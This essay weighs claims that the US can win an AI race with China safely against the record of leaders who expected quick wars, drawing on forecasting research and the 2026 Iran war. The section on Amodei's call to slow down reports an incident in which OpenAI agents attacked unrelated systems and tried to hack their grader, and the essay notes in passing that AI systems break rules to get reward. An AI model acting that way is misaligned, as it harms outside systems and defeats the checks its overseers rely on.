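# Overconfidence before wars as evidence about winning an AI race safely

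## What it means to win an AI race safely

An AI race is a competition between states or firms to be the first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any that exists today. The best-known race is between the United States and China. Many people who favour racing make a safe-win claim, which is that their side can get there first, gain a decisive lead and keep control of the AI, all with acceptable losses. Leaders who start wars have often made a similar claim. They expected a quick victory with bearable losses, and many of them got a long war instead. The question is whether that record should reduce our trust in safe-win claims about AI, and if so, by how much.

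In 2026, President Donald Trump spoke about both winning the AI race and how long a war would last. In September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", and Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he thought winning would help to deal with the technology's risks. In February he had gone to war against Iran alongside Israel. He told *The New York Times* that he meant the strikes to last "four to five weeks", a remark that Denaro (2026) revisited in July in *Wait, I Thought We Won the War Already?*. At the end of August, Madhani (2026) reported in *Trump used to say he saw a quick end* that the war was still going on after six months.

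One bad forecast about Iran is very weak evidence about AI. It could have been bad luck, and a person can judge one subject poorly and another well. The forecast matters here only if people in charge of large and dangerous contests tend to be overconfident, and if an AI race is such a contest.

### Four ways for the claim to fail

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose between racing and pausing. It allows for three outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss (the rival gets there first without a catastrophe) and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. These categories are useful, but a safe win combines several achievements, and it helps to consider them separately because each can fail while the others succeed.

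The claimant has to reach the goal first. That goal is usually taken to be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence might be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs. This part of the claim fails if a rival reaches superintelligence first or if nobody reaches it.

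An AI race may not have a finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race ended with the Moon landing, whereas competition in AI has no fixed endpoint and offers only temporary leads. The strength of this argument depends on what one expects superintelligence to be like. Someone who expects that AI will soon improve itself, and that the first system to do so will pull away from all the others, has a finish line in mind, though a vague one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would compound fast enough for one system to pull away like this.

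The lead also has to be decisive, meaning large enough for its holder to overrule or disarm every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), describing a "decisive strategic advantage" as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that advocates of racing usually choose milder words. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz thinks they mean roughly what Bostrom meant. Some definitions, such as the one in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), also require that the leader be able to hold the advantage indefinitely.

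A failure to gain a decisive advantage is easy to overlook because the leading side would still look like a winner. Mateusz imagines a United States that could be sure of beating its rivals in a war, though with sizeable losses, or one that bargains from strength but still has to compromise. Neither has a decisive advantage. Mateusz also draws a comparison with North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. The comparison is loose because, as Mateusz concedes, no industrial country has much to gain from subduing the island, but it distinguishes having far better technology from being able to impose one's will without unacceptable sacrifices. Arbel and Tokson set a harsher requirement, that a lasting military win would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability ever to do AI research, or threatening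 it with annihilation until it submits. A lead that the rival closes within a year falls well short of this.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Official definitions differ on how permanent the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which might be temporary.

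Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, address the disagreement by grading events by how severe they are and how hard they are to halt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss is permanent and as bad as possible, and their example is human extinction. A deviation does not refute a claim to have won safely. AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, as Rendall and colleagues note, and their makers have so far been able to correct them. A strict loss does refute the claim. Bounded losses are harder to judge. If people regain control of the system, control has in a sense survived, and the damage should be counted among the harms of winning.

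The remaining part of the safe-win claim, that the harm done by winning is acceptable, is the hardest to pin down because what counts as acceptable depends on who is judging. A country might reach superintelligence first, hold a decisive lead and keep the system obedient, but the claim would still be false if it had fought a war with a nuclear-armed rival on the way. The claim would also be false if the country avoided war but a handful of officials and executives ended up with all the power, which is one of the dangers that Mateusz lists. It would fail too if the weapons and weaknesses the country created in the rush spread and left it less secure than before, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) predicts.

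Whether a win was acceptable also depends on risks that did not come true. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and they express the harm as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. For a state that is certain to finish first and would gain nothing by waiting, racing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). People who think the catastrophe could be extinction will put the multiple far higher. A state that raced and avoided catastrophe would not have shown that the risk was acceptable, least of all to the people in other countries whom it exposed to the same risk without asking them.

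The parts also conflict, because cutting back on testing improves the odds of being first but worsens the odds of keeping control. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, openly accepted that trade-off when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those its makers intended. His position is clearer than the idea that winning will itself take care of the risks, which assumes that control follows from being first even though the effort to be first may endanger it.

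### Three kinds of overconfidence

Calling a leader overconfident can mean at least three things, which the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. They start with the example of a student who takes a ten-question quiz.

A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated herself. The expectation that a war with Iran would take four to five weeks looks like the same mistake. An AI company would also make it if it put its chance of keeping control of a superintelligence at 95% when its methods justified only 70%.

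A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her has overrated herself relative to others, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. War almost always involves overplacement because, as Johnson observes in *Overconfidence and War*, opponents rarely fight unless they think they can win. If each side gives itself a 70% chance, the two chances add up to 140%, so one side must be wrong. Johnson argues that before the First World War and in Vietnam, leaders overrated themselves and underrated their enemies. A comparable claim about AI would be Trump's remark in July 2026 that "we're substantially number one", reported in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). It counts as overconfidence only if China is closer than he believes.

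The third kind of overconfidence is overprecision, or too much certainty. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer to questions such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the fighting could last "six days, six weeks. I doubt six months" (CNN, 2003). This is a mixed example, because he had just called the length "not knowable". Baghdad fell within weeks, but American troops were still fighting in Iraq years later. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as being about "things that won't happen", a certainty that is hard to justify given how divided the experts are.

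Someone can show one kind of overconfidence and not another. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks the pattern reverses. They explain this without assuming that people are vain. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and everyone scores two. She senses that it went badly but doesn't fully trust that feeling, so she guesses that she scored three. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, say four. She has overestimated her own score and ranked herself below people who did no better.

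If this carries over from quizzes to superpowers, which is a big leap, then the harder superintelligence is to control, the more one should expect developers to overrate their chances of controlling it. They would also be likely to worry too much that a rival is about to overtake them. That would be a bad combination, because the worry would make them hurry. But it also means that evidence from wars in which leaders underrated their enemies would not apply neatly to a race in which each side may be overrating the other.

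### Belief and bluster

Overconfidence concerns what people believe, which may differ from what they say in public. A president who promises a war of a few weeks may privately expect a year. Leaders have reasons to sound surer than they are. They may want to frighten an opponent or keep the support of allies and voters, and the head of a company may want to reassure investors. Such claims may be reckless or dishonest, but they are not forecasting errors, so boastful speeches do not prove that the speakers misjudged their chances.

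What leaders told one another in private and what they prepared for are better evidence of their beliefs than their public claims. Madhani reported that after six months of the Iran war, American munitions stocks had shrunk enough to cause concern about readiness elsewhere. This is consistent with a sincere expectation of a short war, though governments also run short of munitions for other reasons. Belief and bluster are also hard to separate in practice. Johnson suggests that natural selection may have favoured overconfidence partly because it helped people to bluff, and presumably a boast is more convincing when the person making it believes it. The private record on AI is mostly closed, so it is often impossible to tell whether a public claim that someone can win the race safely is a forecast or bluster.

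### Judging a claim by its record

Two more terms, reference class and calibration, come from the study of forecasting. Suppose a builder tells a family that he is 90% sure of finishing their new kitchen in four weeks. Besides studying his plan, the family could ask how his last twenty kitchens went. Those twenty jobs are a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chances in a new one. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If the builder was 90% sure each time but finished only eight kitchens on schedule, his calibration is poor, since a well-calibrated builder would have finished about eighteen. The family might reasonably lower his 90% to something closer to 40%, and the amount they take off is a discount.

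A builder may object that other kitchen renovations are a poor guide to this one because this kitchen is smaller or he has hired a better plumber, and he may be right. The family has to judge which past projects are comparable. Similarly, much of the argument about AI and war is about whether wars belong in the reference class for an AI race, meaning the set of past cases used to predict how it will go.

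There are three views on whether an AI race can be won safely. The first is that it can, because the leading side has real advantages and can turn them into a decisive lead, and that holding back would only give someone worse control of the future. The second is that the war record counts against such claims, because confident people with good information and much at stake have repeatedly made similar promises and been wrong. The third is that the record proves less than it seems to, partly because it leaves out the wars that leaders considered and then avoided (a selection effect).

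People who hold these views disagree about how closely an AI race resembles a war, whether new weapons have led to the quick victories their owners expected, and whether democracies choose their contests better than other states do. They also disagree about whether formal dissent, such as appointing someone to argue against the plan, improves leaders' forecasts. Those who agree that some discount is warranted still disagree about its size.

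## The case that the race can be won safely

Winning the AI race became official American policy in July 2025, when the Trump administration published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*. Trump told an AI summit that America had started the race and "is going to win it", a remark that the White House posted online. The plan's aims were faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership in diplomacy and security. The White House, in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), called the result a new era of "artificial intelligence dominance". The plan stated that America could be first and stay on top. It also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems, but gave no assurance that the research would succeed.

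Trump has gone further than his own plan. In January 2026 he said that America was leading China "by a lot". Tuquero rated this half true for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (2026), noting that America had a commanding lead in chips but that Chinese models were only a few months behind. In September Trump wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, 2026). He also repeated, in capitals, that whoever wins AI wins.

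Trump's remarks come close to asserting all four parts of a safe win. They imply that being first settles the contest, that a capable president keeps the technology in check, and that the warnings concern things that won't happen. On control, he argues that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. That power would help against a company that misbehaves, but much less if a company obeyed every order and still could not control what it had built.

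### A lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human experts by about 2027 and to pass them soon afterwards. He thought controlling superintelligence was a solvable technical problem, but that people could easily get it wrong if they rushed. How much they would have to rush depended on the size of their lead. A country two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months to find out why its newest system behaves oddly and still be eighteen months ahead, whereas a country with a two-month lead would fall behind. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to guard its AI secrets much more closely, build up a healthy lead and be willing to use part of it to work on safety.

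Hegseth was willing to give up some safety for speed, whereas Aschenbrenner thought that speed early on would pay for safety later.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, quantifies America's lead over China, starting with compute, the advanced chips on which companies train and run AI models. It cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Nvidia's output understates the American total, because Google and Amazon also make their own chips. The paper also quotes an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions on chip sales.

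The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Anthropic put it at "at least several months", and explained why the large advantage in chips had not produced a longer one. Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent foreign data centres that hold them, and train their own models on answers collected from American ones through thousands of fake accounts, a practice called distillation. Anthropic thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed off these routes, and that the two countries would otherwise be about level. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, had already told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

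Anthropic says a long lead would make AI safer. When rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would relieve both pressures and, Anthropic argues, give the US government more influence over how China handles safety.

A similar calculation suggests that ordinary safety measures would shorten the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. If safety rules made every American training run 5% more expensive, the tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.5-fold, which by Alexander's conversion would shorten the lead by a week or two. This is a good reply to the claim that testing will make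 America lose the race to China. It doesn't apply to long delays, because a six-month pause takes six months off the lead however many chips America has.

The argument that a lead over China would give American companies time for safety has two weak points. First, it assumes that an advantage in chips would produce a long lead. Anthropic may be right that Chinese models are so close because of smuggling and distillation, in which case better enforcement would widen the gap. But the gap might also be small because compute matters less than Anthropic thinks, and then even perfect enforcement would not produce the 12-to-24-month lead. Second, American companies are also racing one another, so a two-year lead over China would give Anthropic no slack if OpenAI were two weeks behind.

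In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, asks how that became 2028. This objection seems weak, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. In June 2026 Amodei still thought, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that powerful AI was likely within a year or two if the trend held. The newsletter's stronger objection is that the competition may not be decided entirely within those two years. Anthropic, like Arbel and Tokson, sees no finish line, so it is claiming only a long and useful lead, not a decisive advantage.

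### The lesser evil

Another argument for racing, which even someone pessimistic about control can accept, is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and it would be worse if a dictatorship or a careless developer built it. Amodei made this argument in September 2026, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks of misalignment that American companies "are carefully preventing". If those projects succeeded despite the risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones.

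On this argument, a country's leaders could be right to race even if they believed the race would probably end in catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 100 to the country, a safe win by its rival is worth 50, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the rival would run a 30% risk of catastrophe, holding back is worth 35 (70% of 50). If the country is sure to finish first by racing, racing is worth more than 35 as long as its own risk of catastrophe is below 65%.

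The result depends heavily on how bad the rival's victory would be. People who think the catastrophe would be human extinction may regard life under Chinese dominance as very bad but far better than extinction. If they value Chinese dominance at 90, holding back is worth 63, and racing makes sense only if its risk is below 37%. The result also depends on how careful the rival would be. If the rival's risk were only 10%, holding back would be worth 81, and the limit would drop to 19%.

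Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests measured whether criminals could misuse a model, which is a different danger from losing control of it. The loss-of-control incident that worried Amodei most in 2026 involved American AI agents, which makes "carefully preventing" hard to accept as a description of the whole industry. The incident doesn't show that American companies are more careless, because their models are also more capable and so have more opportunity to do damage.

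Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. China might have more AI in its factories while America had the better model for mathematics, and neither advantage would by itself let one country dominate the other. Bauschard also thinks Amodei is inconsistent to fear that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. This criticism is unfair, because the passage he quotes allows for both outcomes. A more serious worry is that an overwhelming American lead might make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act. They might then attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects, and the race would have caused a war that holding back might have avoided.

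The lesser-evil argument also depends on China racing, or at least being ready to race if America stopped, which is disputed. And it covers only two options, racing and giving up, so someone who accepts every step of it could still prefer that both sides slow down.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In 2023, he had thought this idea made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong. He compared studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, there was plenty to learn from the models, and two developments had convinced him that people needed more time to learn it.

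First, Amodei wrote that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. He feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He added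 that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree with one another.
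3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

The second step would address the race among American companies, which a lead over China does not stop. If they all slow down together, none of them loses its place. Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

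The American lead may be too short for the delay Amodei hoped for. He accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Yet he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" by slowing down, and Anthropic had estimated the lead in May at several months or more. If the lead is, say, eight months, a year's delay would put America four months behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months might cover a year's delay, but Anthropic hoped to have that lead by 2028, and Amodei feared a dangerous swarm during 2027.

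Subtracting the length of a delay from the American lead may overstate how much of the lead would be lost. If Chinese companies keep up partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would slow them too. Tighter chip controls might also offset some of the loss. Even so, the democracies probably could not delay for an extra year or two on their own without losing most of their lead. A delay that long seems to require China's cooperation, which is the step that depends least on Amodei or his fellow executives.

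### The replies

Several rivals agreed with Amodei within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said it had been "a primary topic of discussions" at his company in recent weeks, according to Gupta (2026) in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Public pressure may have influenced the timing. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

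Critics replied that slowing down would help China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that it would let adversaries with no such qualms catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was an attempt to get rules that favoured them, or an election-season stunt.

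In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf came from the opposite direction. He wants AI companies regulated and agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit on the pace of development is attractive to whichever company is ahead. Karpf's point and Sacks's are both reasons to care about who sets the pace and who checks it, but neither shows that the proposal is wrong.

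Trump opposed slowing down. The day after the essay appeared, he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, without saying what, but Superville and Tang reported that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. At the end of the month he brought AI executives to the White House, where six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the public needed to trust that the technology works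 as intended.

The accord makes some progress towards Amodei's first step, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The prospects for his third step are mixed. The White House moved towards setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents when Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, visited in September. Soon afterwards Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

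In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He still opposed a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits were great, and that AI could be built safely, adding, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

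### Who is confident, and of what

These people are making quite different claims, even though all of them want America to stay ahead.

| Claimant | Being first | Decisive lead | Keeping control | Acceptable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Yes | Yes, because whoever wins AI wins | Yes, under a strong president | Yes, because the feared harms won't happen |
| Action plan, 2025 | Yes | Aims at dominance | A subject for research | No claim |
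| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Achievable with much tighter security | Yes, for whoever has superintelligence | Solvable, but easy to get wrong | No promise |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Achievable with tighter chip controls | A lead of one to two years, with no finish line | Easier with a long lead | No promise |
| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Authoritarian states must not be first | A danger if China has it | Possible with enough care and time | Risks can become "very small" |

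Trump sounds most like a leader who promises a short war. He expects to win, thinks winning will be decisive, and dismisses the harm the race could do. If past leaders who talked like this were usually wrong, that is a reason to doubt him, provided he believes what he says.

The comparison fits Amodei less well, because there is no confident promise of an easy victory for the war record to undermine. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he declared a deep belief in "our ability to prevail", but the essay was about how grave the risks were. Basu reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors also acknowledged the danger, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the prospectus is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately expect.

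Racing out of dread of a Chinese victory still has a parallel in leaders who went to war doubting they would win. Japan's leaders had serious doubts in 1941, but an American oil embargo was weakening them every month and they thought waiting would be worse. If they misjudged their position, part of the mistake was overestimating the danger of waiting. People who race could likewise overestimate how bad a Chinese victory would be or how likely it is.

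Amodei is also confident about his own side's future conduct. He expects careful developers to make the risks very small, and he expects Anthropic to recognise if it can't build AI safely and then to stop. Stopping would mean giving up an enormous amount of money just when a rival seemed about to win. There is some evidence of how executives treat warnings under such pressure. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

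## The case for a discount: leaders who expected quick wars

Nobody has yet won or lost a race to superintelligence, so the people who promise to win one safely have no track record. The record of leaders who started wars is relevant because they too faced a rival, had advisers with secret information, and stood to lose a great deal if they were wrong. If such leaders are usually overconfident, the people running an AI race probably are too, unless something about AI makes them more careful.

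In *Overconfidence and War*, the political scientist Dominic Johnson asks why wars happen when they are so destructive that both sides would usually do better to strike a bargain. If two governments agreed that one of them would seize a province after a year of fighting, the weaker one could hand it over at the start and neither would lose any soldiers. Johnson thinks wars happen because leaders have the same "positive illusions" as everyone else. They exaggerate their own virtue, their control over events and how well things will turn out. Both sides can then expect to win, so neither will accept the terms that the other thinks fair.

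Two of Johnson's four cases are the First World War and Vietnam. He argues that in the other two, the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, weaker illusions helped leaders find a peaceful way out. Munich is an awkward example because Britain and France avoided war by letting Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and eleven months later they were at war with him anyway. Historians still argue about whether they should have fought in 1938, so fewer illusions may not have led to a better decision.

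Four cases are too few to show how common overconfidence is. *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), Johnson's commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found at least some false optimism about relative strength before every major war since 1740. But "at least some" is a weak standard, and a historian who knows which side lost can easily conclude that it was too hopeful. A better test would record how sure people are before they learn the answer.

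### How often officials are right when they feel sure

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, ran such a test on the kind of people who advise governments about war. He surveyed 1,894 students at four defence colleges, all military officers or civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to attend such a college. In most classes more than 90% of the students took part, so the results aren't limited to people who were especially keen to take the test.

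Each official read 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, for example that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials made 63,130 judgments in total, most of them as percentages.

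When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true about 32% of the time. Their answers of 0% or 100% were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman had some of them use words instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident as the officials.

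Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If statements given 90% are true only 57% of the time, the average score for them is about 0.35. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

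The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but being too sure of their answers hurt their scores. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less extreme.

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. A list of trick questions could make anybody look overconfident, but it wouldn't explain why the chances given for two opposite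 statements added up to more than 100%.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. In his example, American analysts in 2002 considered whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. They had organised their work around that explanation, although there was evidence that the tubes were for ordinary rockets, as they turned out to be. The same habit could distort a war plan. Planners usually ask how likely an invasion is to succeed, and staff who estimate that will probably be more hopeful than staff who estimate the chance that it will fail.

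The survey's main weakness is that officials answered quickly, with nothing at stake. Friedman says that their answers measure intuition, while a government can spend months on a war plan. Slower work can be much better. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts weren't confident enough. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over the years. So overconfidence in government isn't inevitable, and even a two-minute warning reduced it among the officials Friedman surveyed.

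Leaders don't always use the slower work. Friedman notes that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country after removing Saddam Hussein. A war plan also consists largely of forecasts, and the officials in the survey were even more overconfident about forecasts than about facts. This may be only because the forecasts were harder, but predicting the course of a war is also hard.

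### Confident players attack more

Friedman's officials had no decision to make. *Overconfidence in Wargames*, a 2006 paper by Johnson and several colleagues, reported an experiment that linked confidence to the choice to attack. About 200 volunteers each led an imaginary country in a dispute with another player's country over newly discovered diamonds. They could bargain, build up their forces or go to war. Before the game, each player predicted their final rank, from 1st to 200th.

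Accurate predictions of the players' places would have averaged about 100, but the actual average was well inside the top half. Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted higher places for themselves, on average, than players who didn't. The players who expected to do best tended to do worse than the others. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

Johnson and his colleagues didn't test whether making people more confident leads them to attack, so it may just be that aggressive people are also confident. How badly the confident players did also depends on how much the game's rules reward attacking. And volunteers risk much less than presidents do. Still, if more confident leaders are also more likely to attack, those who start wars will be more overconfident than leaders in general.

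### How often initiators win

Real wars loosely fit this picture. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut used the Correlates of War database and found that initiators won 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, but only 33% of the 23 that began after 1945. Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) uses his own database of wars involving rising and great powers. He reports that initiators since 1648 have won only about half of their wars militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

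The downward trend depends on which wars one counts. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a study of great-power wars by Wang and Ray, in which initiators won 74% of the time in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth. Lebow's gap between military victories (half) and achieved war aims (a quarter) seems more relevant to AI, because a country could likewise build superintelligence first without winning safely.

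A poor success rate doesn't prove overconfidence, because a leader may knowingly take a gamble. Many historians think Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, attacked Israel in 1973 knowing he couldn't win on the battlefield. He hoped a war would force negotiations over the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Whether a failed war was a miscalculation depends on what its leaders expected.

Lebow studied significant uses of force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. The leaders often had information available that would have corrected them, and they ignored it. Lebow's figure may be too high, because he already knew how most of these conflicts had ended, which makes mistakes easier to see. But he also describes how leaders come to make these mistakes. When they badly need a venture to succeed, they avoid assessing it seriously because doing so might make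 them anxious.

### The war on Iran

Trump's forecast of "four to five weeks" for the 2026 war with Iran was nearly right about the opening of the war and badly wrong about the rest. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February with hundreds of air strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their aims included overthrowing the government and ending the threat of an Iranian nuclear weapon. The forecast was close about the length of the bombing, since the first ceasefire began on 8 April, after 39 days.

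Iran's response prolonged the war. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab states that host American bases. It also blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass. Iranian officials had threatened for decades to close the strait, so American planners had good reason to expect it. The closure set off a worldwide fuel crisis. The Iranian government survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

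Soon after the April ceasefire, the United States began its own blockade of Iran. On 17 June Trump signed an agreement to end the war. It called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) described the waiver as a major concession. The peace lasted about three weeks, until Iran attacked merchant ships in July and the ceasefire collapsed. By 13 July each country was claiming to control the strait, according to AP's *US and Iran vie for Strait of Hormuz* (2026). CBS News' *U.S.-Iran War Latest* reported that the fighting continued through the summer, with new American strikes after attacks on tankers.

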